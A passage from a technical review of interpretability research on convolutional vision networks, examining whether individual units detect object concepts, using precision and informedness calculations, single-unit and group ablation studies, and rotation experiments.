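For the butterfly unit, Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% at the best threshold, but this cannot be the share of photographs without a Monarch that activate the unit. The unit's informedness of 0.82 means that this share is at most 18%, and because recall is no more than 94%, it is at most about 12%.

The 99% is a different quantity, the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs. The paper describes it this way in the results and labels it a "false alarm proportion" in a graph, although its methods section defines the false-alarm rate in the usual way. The share depends heavily on how rare the class is. Only one in 581 images in the collection is a Monarch, so a unit that fired at random would have a share of 99.8%.

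In the next table, the unit's recall stays at 94% and its false-alarm rate at 12%, and only the frequency of the class changes.

| Share of images that show the class | Share of active images that do not show it |
|---|---|
| 0.17% (as in the study) | 98.7% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 11% |

The first row also shows that "above 99%" is slightly too high to fit the other reported numbers, as it is for the unit with an informedness of 0.91, where the share can be at most about 98%. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the conclusion.

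The false alarms still matter despite this rarity. The lowest false-alarm share that Gale and colleagues report for any unit is 96%, or 24 false alarms for every hit. With at least 1,018 hits, the butterfly unit must therefore be active on more than 24,000 images without a Monarch. Other kinds of butterfly can't account for that many images, which would fill more than 18 ImageNet classes of about 1,300 photographs each. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

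This number also depends on the choice of threshold. Informedness gives equal weight to the share of Monarchs missed and the share of other images wrongly included. When there are 580 times as many other images as Monarchs, the threshold that maximizes informedness can admit very many of them to gain a few more Monarchs. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more Monarchs. The study reports results at two extremes, 98% precision with 5% recall and under 4% precision with at least 82% recall, but results between these extremes would be needed to show whether the unit is a usable detector.

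### Units for buses

To check whether the result was specific to AlexNet, Gale and colleagues examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors. They took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" from each of three networks, two of which had learned to classify scenes, and tested it on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has three bus classes: school bus, trolleybus and minibus.

| Network and training images | Average output for buses | Average output for other images | Top-image precision |
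|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.53 |

None of the three reaches 0.75. The first unit's average output is three times as high for buses as for other images, yet no bus is among its top images, so something else must activate it more strongly. The VGG-16 unit does much better than chance. If the 1,000 classes are of similar size, the three bus classes make up about 0.3% of the images, so buses are roughly 180 times as common among the unit's top images as in the collection.

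These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2014. The 2014 workers judged only the active region of each image, while Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's label for the whole photograph. If a photograph labelled "parking meter" has a bus in the background and the unit responds to the bus, a worker in 2014 would have accepted the image, but it counts as an error under the 2020 measure.

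ImageNet's classes are also narrow, and the precision of an AlexNet unit is the share of its top 60 images that come from the most common class. If a unit responded to dogs in general and its top images were spread evenly over six breeds, workers would label it "dog" with a precision of 100%, but the 2020 measure would give it 17%. The butterfly unit scores well partly because one ImageNet class happens to match what its top images have in common.

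### Whether subtypes explain the errors

If Places-CNN has one unit for each of six types of lamp, each unit must miss most lamps. Low recall for "lamp" would then result from each unit detecting only one type, not from a defect in the units. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Gale and colleagues make this argument. It is an inference from the 2014 claim about subtypes, and its strength depends on which errors the units make.

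In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 photographs, 600 contain lamps, with 100 photographs for each of six lamp subtypes. Each unit is active on 90% of the photographs of its own subtype, none of the other lamp photographs, and 1% of the 9,400 photographs without lamps. It therefore has 90 hits and 94 false alarms.

| Units and class | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
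| One unit, for all lamps | 90 | 94 | 15% | 49% | 0.14 |
| One unit, for its own subtype | 90 | 94 | 90% | 49% | 0.89 |
| Six units together, each with different false alarms | 540 | 564 | 90% | 49% | 0.84 |
| Six units together, all with the same false alarms | 540 | 94 | 90% | 85% | 0.89 |

One unit looks nearly useless as a detector of the class "lamp", with an informedness of 0.14. Narrowing the label or adding the other five units raises recall from 15% to 90%. Precision stays at 49% in both cases, because neither change removes the photographs without lamps. Precision rises only if the units make the same mistakes, so that the other five add hits but no new false alarms.

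Subtypes can therefore explain low recall but not false alarms. This limits the argument's use against Gale and colleagues, because their butterfly unit finds at least 82% of Monarchs at its best threshold, and its weakness is that tens of thousands of other images also activate it. The argument is more relevant to units with a broad label, such as the bus units. One of these might respond mainly to school buses, which could be tested by comparing its response rates for the three bus classes.

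Some labels in the 2014 paper are already narrower than "lamp". In its figure of example units, three are labeled as ceiling lamps and one as a desk lamp, and the SUN database has separate names for the two kinds. Finer labels can therefore replace part of the subtype argument, but they don't explain how the three ceiling-lamp units differ.

### Evidence for broader detection

Some results suggest that units can cover much more of a class than one subtype. Zhou and colleagues also tested the objects they had found in pool5 against the outlined photographs of the SUN database. For eight of the classes, they reported the Jaccard index, which is another name for IoU, and average precision. To calculate average precision, one lowers the threshold step by step, notes the precision at each new hit, and averages these values over all members of the class. Random ranking gives an average precision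 about equal to the share of images that contain the object.

| Object class | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |

Zhou and colleagues take these scores as strong evidence that the units detect the objects. This seems right for beds, because a unit that found only one in six beds and ranked the rest at random would score not much above 17%, unless beds were very common in the collection. The evidence is weak for wardrobes. Billiard tables have a fairly high average precision but a very low IoU, so the network may often recognise that a billiard table is present without outlining it well.

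The paper gives one score per class and doesn't specify whether the score for "building" comes from one of the fifteen building units or from several combined. If it comes from several, 47.2% is weak evidence of how well any single unit detects buildings. Buildings are also among the most common objects in the database, so random ranking would score higher for them than for billiard tables.

Unit 150, the airplane unit in the VGG-16 scene network, is a clearer case because Bau and colleagues tested it alone. They used it to distinguish ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliner and warplane, from the other classes. They labeled an image an airplane when the unit's peak output exceeded 23.4, and achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 85.6%. Guessing gives 50%.

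That corresponds to an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1, or about 0.71. Since specificity can't exceed 1, the unit must be active on at least 71% of the airplanes. If the two classes are of similar size, it can't respond to only one of them, because its recall would then be at most about half. This layer has more than one airplane unit, so a class can have several units without each one responding to only a small part of the class.

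An IoU of only 9.0% is compatible with this result. The classification test requires only one high output anywhere in the picture, while IoU also requires the active region to match the airplane's outline. The 1% threshold further lowers the IoU for objects that cover little area. If airplanes covered 0.2% of all pixels, a unit active on 1% of all pixels could not have an IoU above 20%, even if its active region included every airplane. With these figures, an IoU of 9.0% would mean that the unit covered about half of all airplane pixels.

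Unit 150 nevertheless has a lower informedness than the butterfly unit, 0.71 against 0.82. Bau and colleagues present unit 150 as an object detector, while Gale and colleagues deny that the butterfly unit is one, so the different verdicts don't follow from these scores alone. Balanced accuracy ignores how rare a class is. If unit 150 makes errors at the same rate on airplanes and on other images, and airplanes are two of 1,000 equally large classes, about 99% of the ImageNet photographs that activate it show something else. In a sample with as many airplanes as other images, the figure would be 14%.

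Bau and colleagues come closest to the subtype argument in their tests of the kitchen generator. They used unit 314 to predict whether a generated picture would contain a large window, and were right 78.2% of the time. Some pictures had large windows although the unit was inactive, and they suggest that other units could have produced those windows. A generator's units help make the picture rather than respond to it, but in a scene-recognition network, too, one unit may miss examples of a class that another unit detects.

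### Standards for a detector

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. They describe a strict standard, which requires a unit to separate its class perfectly, and a moderate one, which requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at the same threshold. With the criteria from the other studies, there are at least five possible standards. The 0.7 in the third row is an arbitrary cut-off for illustration.

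| Standard | Met by | Not met by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 75% of the top images fit the label | Butterfly unit 1199 (98%) | The three bus units (0%, 27% and 53%) |
| IoU above 0.04 | Airplane unit 150 and the three bus units | Units without a matching concept in the word list |
| Informedness above 0.7 at the best threshold | Butterfly units 1199 and 3290, airplane unit 150 | The invented lamp unit, for all lamps (0.14) |
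| More hits than misses and than false alarms | Beds in Places-CNN | Wardrobes in Places-CNN |
| Every member of the class above every other image | A unit for the letter "j" in a small network for short-term memory | All 5,210 AlexNet units in the 2020 study |

The fourth-row entries for beds and wardrobes follow from their average precision scores. If precision never exceeded 50% once recall had passed 50%, the average could be no higher than 75%. Beds score 81.1%, so some threshold must give more hits than either misses or false alarms. Wardrobes score only 12.7%, so they have no such threshold. With one, they would score at least 15% even if all the false alarms ranked above the hits.

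The invented desk-lamp unit narrowly fails the moderate standard, with 90 hits and 94 false alarms, even when the class is "desk lamp". With half as many false alarms, it would be a desk-lamp detector by this standard, but still not a lamp detector, because it would miss 510 of the 600 lamps. The published figures don't show whether the butterfly unit would pass at a threshold between the two extremes. Unit 150 passes in a sample with equal numbers of airplanes and other images, but to pass in the whole of ImageNet it would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%.

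## What removing units shows about their role

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by removing it and recording what the network then gets wrong, a procedure called ablation. Recall and IoU don't measure this, because they only compare a unit's output with the picture. A unit can respond to nearly every bed in a collection and still have no influence on the network's answers, for example if the next layer gives its output almost no weight.

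### Two measures of damage

The usual way to remove a unit is to set its output to zero at every position and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Later layers then receive the same signal from a lamp unit as they would if it had detected no lamp. Another option is to replace the unit's output with its average output. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They therefore used zeros throughout.

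Damage can mean a loss of accuracy over all classes or on a single class. If every scene class has the same number of test images, the overall loss from removing unit *k* is the average of the losses on the individual classes:

$$\Delta(k) = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\Delta_c(k)$$

If removing a unit took one scene class from 100% accuracy to 0% and left the other 364 unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 percentage points. A unit can therefore be indispensable for one kind of scene while barely affecting overall accuracy.

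Both measures describe how much a trained network relies on a unit, but not whether the network could learn to work without that unit. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. After one more pass through the training images, the network's accuracy (counting its top five guesses) was within a percentage point of the original.

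Whether a network can recover through retraining seems to depend on which units are removed. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), the accuracy of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 stayed near chance after the 10% of neurons with the largest weights were removed, even with 20 passes of retraining. The networks recovered when neurons from any other range of weights were removed.

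### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this preference with a class-selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average output on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average output on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

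In a scene network, the classes in this formula would be scene classes, not object classes. Suppose a bed unit's output averages 6 on bedrooms and 0.5 on other scenes, which gives an index of 0.85. A lamp unit whose output averages 2 on its best scene class and 1 on the rest scores 0.33. The lamp unit might detect lamps perfectly and still score lower, because lamps appear in many kinds of room.

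Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and measured the increase in test loss, the error that training reduces. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

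They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network, but noted that they had not tested selectivity for features, the kind that matters for lamp units. Ukita (2018), as summarised in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), tested one such feature, the orientation of lines, and found that removing strongly tuned units lowered accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones.

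#### Layers and redundancy

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argue in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that comparing neurons across layers can hide the relationship between how much information a neuron carries about the class and how much harm removing it does. In their networks, neurons in later layers generally carried more class information than those in earlier layers, but they were also more redundant, so removing them did less harm. Informative neurons therefore looked unimportant across the whole network. Within a single layer, removing the most informative neurons usually did the most damage, at least in networks that replace negative totals with zero, as AlexNet does.

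This explains only part of the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at later layers separately and found no relationship there. The experiments also differ because Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected networks and removed neurons cumulatively instead of one at a time. They chose cumulative removal because losing one neuron from a redundant layer often has almost no effect.

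Two layers of their CIFAR-10 network differed in redundancy. In the third hidden layer, about 70 neurons were active. Removing them all left the network unable to classify, while keeping only those 70 preserved almost all of its accuracy. In the fourth, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network failed, so some of those 250 could evidently substitute for others.

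Leavitt and Morcos later added a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need to learn class-selective units and that learning them sometimes impairs performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data. Neither result shows how much a trained scene network relies on its object units.

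### Damage to particular scenes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit test on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and measured accuracy separately for each scene class. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

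With 200 test images per class, these losses amount to 46 hostel images and 30 bedroom images. The overall loss of 0.2 points is about 146 of the 73,000 test images, so these two classes account for roughly half of the overall loss. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

Removing any single unit from the last convolutional layer changed overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one scene class by over 10 points. Removing a selective unit reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both the overall drop and the drop in the worst-affected class.

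The largest loss among 365 classes will be sizeable even if a unit does nothing special, so the 10-point figure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer for comparison. The largest loss was smaller than when they removed units, which suggests that picking the worst case doesn't fully explain the damage.

What a unit responds to also helps predict which scene class is damaged most by its removal. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on those of two others. Given how well each unit matched the concepts in Network Dissection, the classifier correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38.7% of the units. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Given class selectivity instead, the classifier was right for 38.1%. With 512 test units, that difference is about three units,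 too few to favour either measure.

### Removing the most important units together

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given scene class. Averaged over all classes, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Accuracy started at about 50%, so by then the network had lost most of its ability to recognise the class. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

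In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on a scene class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on held-out images, which prevents chance errors in the ranking from inflating the result. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
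|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, the same measure used for the airplane unit, so its losses aren't comparable with those for the bed unit. If the share of bedrooms a network classifies correctly falls by 15 percentage points and its false alarm rate stays the same, its balanced accuracy falls by only 7.5 points.

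The ski resort result is typical. Across all 365 scene classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced balanced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6%.

Removing only a unit that has a perfect substitute would not lower accuracy, so that unit would rank low and stay in the network when the top 20 were removed. If the layer had enough of these spare units to recognise ski resorts, accuracy should have stayed high. It fell almost to chance, so any spare units were not enough to recognise ski resorts without the top 20.

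Altering an image to fool the network changes the outputs of the same units. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The outputs of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of the bed, head and sofa units rose in places where the photograph showed no such things. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one.

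### What this implies for units that share an object class

None of these experiments grouped units by object class. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, so removing them together tests how a scene depends on several different objects. The 20 most important units for another scene could include two lamp units or none.

If a network has several bed units and any of them can replace another, removing one should do little harm. Removing the bed unit caused a loss of 23 points on youth hostels, so if the network has other bed units, they did not fully replace it. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many bed units the network has.

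Removing just one of several identical units can still cause damage, because the later layers have fixed weights. Suppose six identical bed units each add 1 to the score for "bedroom". If a photograph's bedroom score leads the next class by 0.8, losing one unit changes the answer. If it leads by 3.5, the network gives the right answer until four units are gone. The damage from removing the bed unit therefore rules out a network in which the remaining units supply all the evidence needed, but not one in which identical units each supply part of it.

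If the units respond to different subtypes instead, removing each one should lower accuracy on different scenes. Removing a desk-lamp unit might lower accuracy on offices, while removing a ceiling-lamp unit might lower it on dining rooms. The bed unit's uneven effect could mean that it responds more strongly to the bunk beds common in hostels. It could equally mean that bedrooms contain more of the other clues the network uses, such as lamps and wardrobes. Results for a second bed unit would help distinguish these explanations.

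Many object units probably help the network recognize several kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the best concept matches tended to be among the four most important for many scene classes, and Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for AlexNet. Removing a lamp unit might therefore cause small losses in a dozen kinds of room. The largest loss on any one class would understate the unit's role, so a test needs to include the loss for every class.

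#### Training with missing units

Morcos and colleagues point out that a network trained with dropout could become robust to it by copying the information in one unit to several others, though it would need only enough copies to withstand the share of units that dropout removes.

Zhou and colleagues switched off half the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random during training. Removing a single unit from the trained network then reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class much less than it did in a normally trained network. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable units, so the network seems to have spread the information over many units that are hard to interpret individually. If it had instead copied the usual bed and waterfall units, the number of interpretable units should have stayed about the same. The network's overall accuracy was also 2% lower, and units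 in the layer below became more important to particular classes.

### Groups of object units in image generators

The closest published tests of units grouped by object class use image generators. A generator makes the test easier because researchers can count an object's pixels in the generated image. A scene classifier has no output for lamps, so researchers can see the effect of removing lamp units only in the scene scores.

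Bau and colleagues (2020) tested a generator trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the units of one layer by IoU with trees and removed increasingly large sets. Removing the top 20 units reduced the number of tree pixels by an average of 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so units outside the top 20 must also be able to produce trees. The kitchen windows that appeared without unit 314 also suggest that other units can produce the same object.

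An earlier study by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), *GAN Dissection*, chose units by their effect instead of their IoU. The effect of a set of units is how much more of the object appears when the units are forced on than when they are forced off. Testing every possible set would take too long, so an algorithm gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the strengths together to increase the effect, with a penalty that kept them small. The researchers report that objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

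In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 of 512 units eliminated most people, curtains and windows. Removing 20 units for tables or chairs made these objects smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs define a conference room, so the generator has not learned to leave them out. Twenty units may also have been too few. In other generators, they counted 31 units for tables and table parts in one layer and 65 for sofas in another. Removing larger sets of table and chair units would test this.

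When the researchers switched on the same 20 door units at different places in church pictures, the new doors differed in size, style and colour to suit the building, and no door appeared in the sky. The surroundings therefore determine much of a door's appearance. The experiment always switched the 20 units on together, so it can't rule out that some of them specialise in different kinds of door.

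These studies removed units in growing sets and didn't compare the effect of removing a set with the effects of removing each of its units alone. They therefore show that several units contribute to representing trees, but not whether two tree units have the same role.

### A test for units of the same class

No published study seems to have removed the units for one object class from a scene classifier both one at a time and as a group. Work on other networks provides most of what such a test would need.

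Meyes and colleagues compared removing one unit with removing two in a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. For some pairs, removing both units did more damage than the two separate removals added together. In one case, the network classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly after either removal alone but wrongly after both. The researchers take this as evidence that the two units represent the same features.

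*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) makes a similar comparison in models that answer questions about pictures. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of the input, and the study removes those that push the model towards what it has learned to expect and away from what the picture shows. In one model, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases no single removal changed the answer. In another model the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Single removals still shifted the scores when the answer stayed the same, so counting only changed answers would have missed the contribution of individual heads.

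In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired the model's recognition of faces, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected it. This test suppressed units in groups rather than one at a time, so it can't show whether the units in a group are copies of one another or respond to different subtypes.

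A same-class test in a scene network could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an object class with several units, such as lamps, and record which photographs activate each unit.
2. Remove each unit alone and measure the change in score and accuracy for every scene class.
3. Remove every pair, then the whole group, then all but one.
4. Repeat the removals with equally large sets of other units.

For two units *A* and *C*, the extra damage from removing both is

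$$E(A,C) = D(A,C) - D(A) - D(C)$$

where *D* is the loss of accuracy on a scene class. The next table gives invented losses for the three lamp units used earlier, of which A and C respond to desk lamps and B to ceiling lamps.

| Units removed | Loss on offices (points) | Loss on dining rooms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 12 |
| A and C | 20 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 12 |
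| All three | 20 | 12 |

Removing A and C together does 20 − 3 − 4 = 13 points more damage on offices than the two separate removals combined, so each unit seems to compensate for the loss of the other. For A and B, the extra damage is zero on both scenes, as expected for units for different subtypes.

Extra damage from removing two units together doesn't by itself prove that they are copies. Suppose a snow unit and a mountain unit each add 1 to the score for "ski resort", and that class leads the next by 1.5 in a photograph. Removing either unit leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it, even though the units respond to different things. The same objection applies to the digit experiment.

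A more direct test would remove A and add its outgoing weights to C's. If the two units always have the same output, C can then replace A completely, as Amjad and colleagues note. If they are near-duplicates, the transfer should restore most of the lost accuracy. If C responds to a different kind of lamp, the transfer can't do this, because C is inactive on the photographs where the network needs A. In Places-CNN, the transfer would have to cover all 36 positions of the pool5 map, because each position has its own weights in the next layer.

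The comparison sets in step 4 should have weights and average outputs similar to those of the units being tested, because removing units with large weights tends to do more damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) goes further by making changes of the same size and at the same positions as the ablation, but unrelated to what the removed part computed. This separates the effect of losing particular information from the effect of disturbing the network. The study also tests for self-repair, in which other parts of a network partly make up for a missing one.

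If removing the whole group does no harm, the units may be redundant with others or unused. *Frivolous Units* (2019) measures these possibilities separately by removing random units to see how many answers stay the same and by analysing how the units' outputs relate to each other.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) points out that testing larger groups of units quickly takes too much computation. Six lamp units form 15 pairs and 63 possible sets, which are easy to test in full. Fifteen building units form 105 pairs but 32,767 sets. If a ResNet really has 37 airplane units, testing all 666 pairs is still manageable, but testing all 137 billion sets is not.

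## Single units, groups of units and directions as the thing to interpret

Researchers who name units usually hope to explain the whole network by reading it one unit at a time. Bau and colleagues concluded in 2020 that observing and manipulating units makes it possible to understand the structure of what a network has learned. The argument for this approach has three premises:

- Units match concepts that people use.
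- The match is special to units, and other ways of dividing up a layer would match concepts less well.
- A unit's name describes what the unit contributes to the network's answers.

In scene-recognition networks, an object class often has several units, and some units respond to several object classes. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, a paper on models that rely on misleading cues, calls it a common assumption that neurons encode human concepts, particularly near the output. The assumption is attractive because anyone who found the unit for a misleading cue could switch it off, but this works only if the cue has no other unit and the unit does nothing else.

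### Labels with more than one concept

If ten units all have the label "bed", we can't tell from the label what any one of them adds. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, gave units longer labels to describe them more precisely. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365.

They first gave each of the 512 units the best single concept from a list of 1,105, as Network Dissection does. Fifteen units got the label "pool table", twelve "house", ten "bed" and eight "car". Each label belonged to 2.61 units on average, so there were about 196 different labels. Only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit, so roughly 430 units shared their label with at least one other.

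A search then combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. At each step it kept the ten labels with the highest IoU and joined each to further concepts. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest label included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports field. Averaged over all units, IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

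The longer labels were also much less likely to coincide.

| Maximum number of concepts in a label | Average number of units per label | Labels that belong to only one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are considerably more specialised than single concepts suggest, meaning that the ten bed units would differ in what they respond to. But longer labels would become unique even for near-duplicates. With 1,105 concepts there are more than a billion ordered triples, before counting the ways to connect them. Two units that respond to almost the same beds may differ by a few pixels, which can be enough to change which combination matches best.

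The labels that still coincide at three concepts are more informative. Four units share the label "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", and three share "sink OR toilet OR bathtub". There are so many possible combinations that two units probably get the same label only if their active regions are very similar, so the units that share a label are good candidates for near-duplicates. For the other bed units, a fairer test would score each unit's label against the active regions of the others, on new photographs. If one unit's label fits a second unit as well as the second unit's own label does, the difference in wording is weak evidence that the two units detect different things.

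Longer labels also leave most of a unit's behaviour undescribed. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the labels cover only the highest activations. They therefore divide a unit's outputs into several ranges and search for a label for each range. La Rosa and Gilpin used this approach again in 2025.

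### Random mixtures of units

The premise that units are special is the one that researchers have tested most directly. The alternative to a unit is a direction, which gives every unit in the layer a weight and adds up the weighted outputs:

$$v \cdot a = \sum_k v_k\, a_k$$

Here *a* is the list of the units' outputs and *v* is the list of weights. A single unit is the direction that gives that unit a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

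In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the top images for single units with those for directions whose weights they chose at random, using a network trained on handwritten digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The images for a random direction had as much in common as the images for a unit. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's outputs as a whole and not in individual units.

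Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no score. A random direction can also have coherent top images just because some photographs are alike. If two photographs produce similar outputs across the whole layer, then *v*·*a* is similar for both, whatever the weights are. Photographs that resemble the top-ranked one will therefore tend to rank just below it. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on the remaining inputs.

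#### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2017 with a score that covers the whole collection of images. They took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes and replaced them with 256 random mixtures:

$$r = Q\,a$$

*Q* is a random rotation, a 256×256 table of weights that turns the whole set of outputs without stretching it. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original outputs exactly. If concepts lie along most directions, the mixtures should match about as many concepts as the units did, though not the same ones. They should match fewer if training aligns concepts with individual units.

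The mixtures of units had 80% fewer unique detectors than the individual units. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found fewer detectors the more they rotated the layer.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues later ran the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, so training on scenes instead of objects can't explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. The method of comparison can explain it, since the top images for one random mixture looked like those of a consistent head detector, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best head unit.

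Detectors disappear because each unit contributes little to a mixture. The squares of the 256 weights in a mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. A lamp unit with an output of 10 adds or subtracts only about 0.6, which the other 255 units easily outweigh.

The same arithmetic suggests a way to test for near-duplicates, though the published totals don't include such a test. If six lamp units are all active on the same lamp, their random weights add up to about √6/16, or 0.15, whereas if each is active on its own type of lamp, each lamp gets a weight of about 0.06. Classes with many near-duplicate units should therefore survive rotation more often than classes whose units respond to different subtypes.

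#### Accuracy after rotation

A rotation need not change the network's output, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn to use random mixtures of units. They took a Places365 AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze everything up to pool5, gave the later layers new random weights and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the random mixtures.

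A network can therefore be accurate without units that match concepts. It can supply the same information about lamps without having a lamp unit, so the absence of a unit for an object is not evidence that the network lacks information about it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization reduces the number of detectors because it makes it easier for training to rotate a layer.

The experiment supports the premise that units are special, at least compared with random directions. In the 2018 ablation study by Zhou and colleagues, removing random directions also did less damage to the worst-affected scene class than removing units did. But random directions are a weak comparison, and neither result shows that a unit matches lamps better than the best direction anyone could find.

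### Units with more than one meaning

Some units respond to more than one kind of object. In GoogLeNet, one unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids. Zhou, Bau and colleagues included both units in a comparison of the two best-matching units per object class in each network, so a unit can match one class well and still respond to something else.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe these units as generalizations of a concept. On that reading, the horse-and-dog unit might respond to four-legged animals and the jet unit to smooth, pale, rounded shapes. Each unit would then have a single meaning that is missing from the word list.

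Some units can't be interpreted as detecting a single feature. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a feature common to all three by generating images that activate the unit, but they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts instead. They call such units polysemantic.

Mu and Andreas estimated how common polysemantic units are in their scene network. They inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept labels by hand, then sorted the units into four groups.

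| What the unit responds to | Example | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | Towers | 50 |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which share vertical rails | 28 |
| A narrower version of a listed concept | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" | 10 |
| At least some unrelated things | Clean rooms, ice and igloos | 40 |

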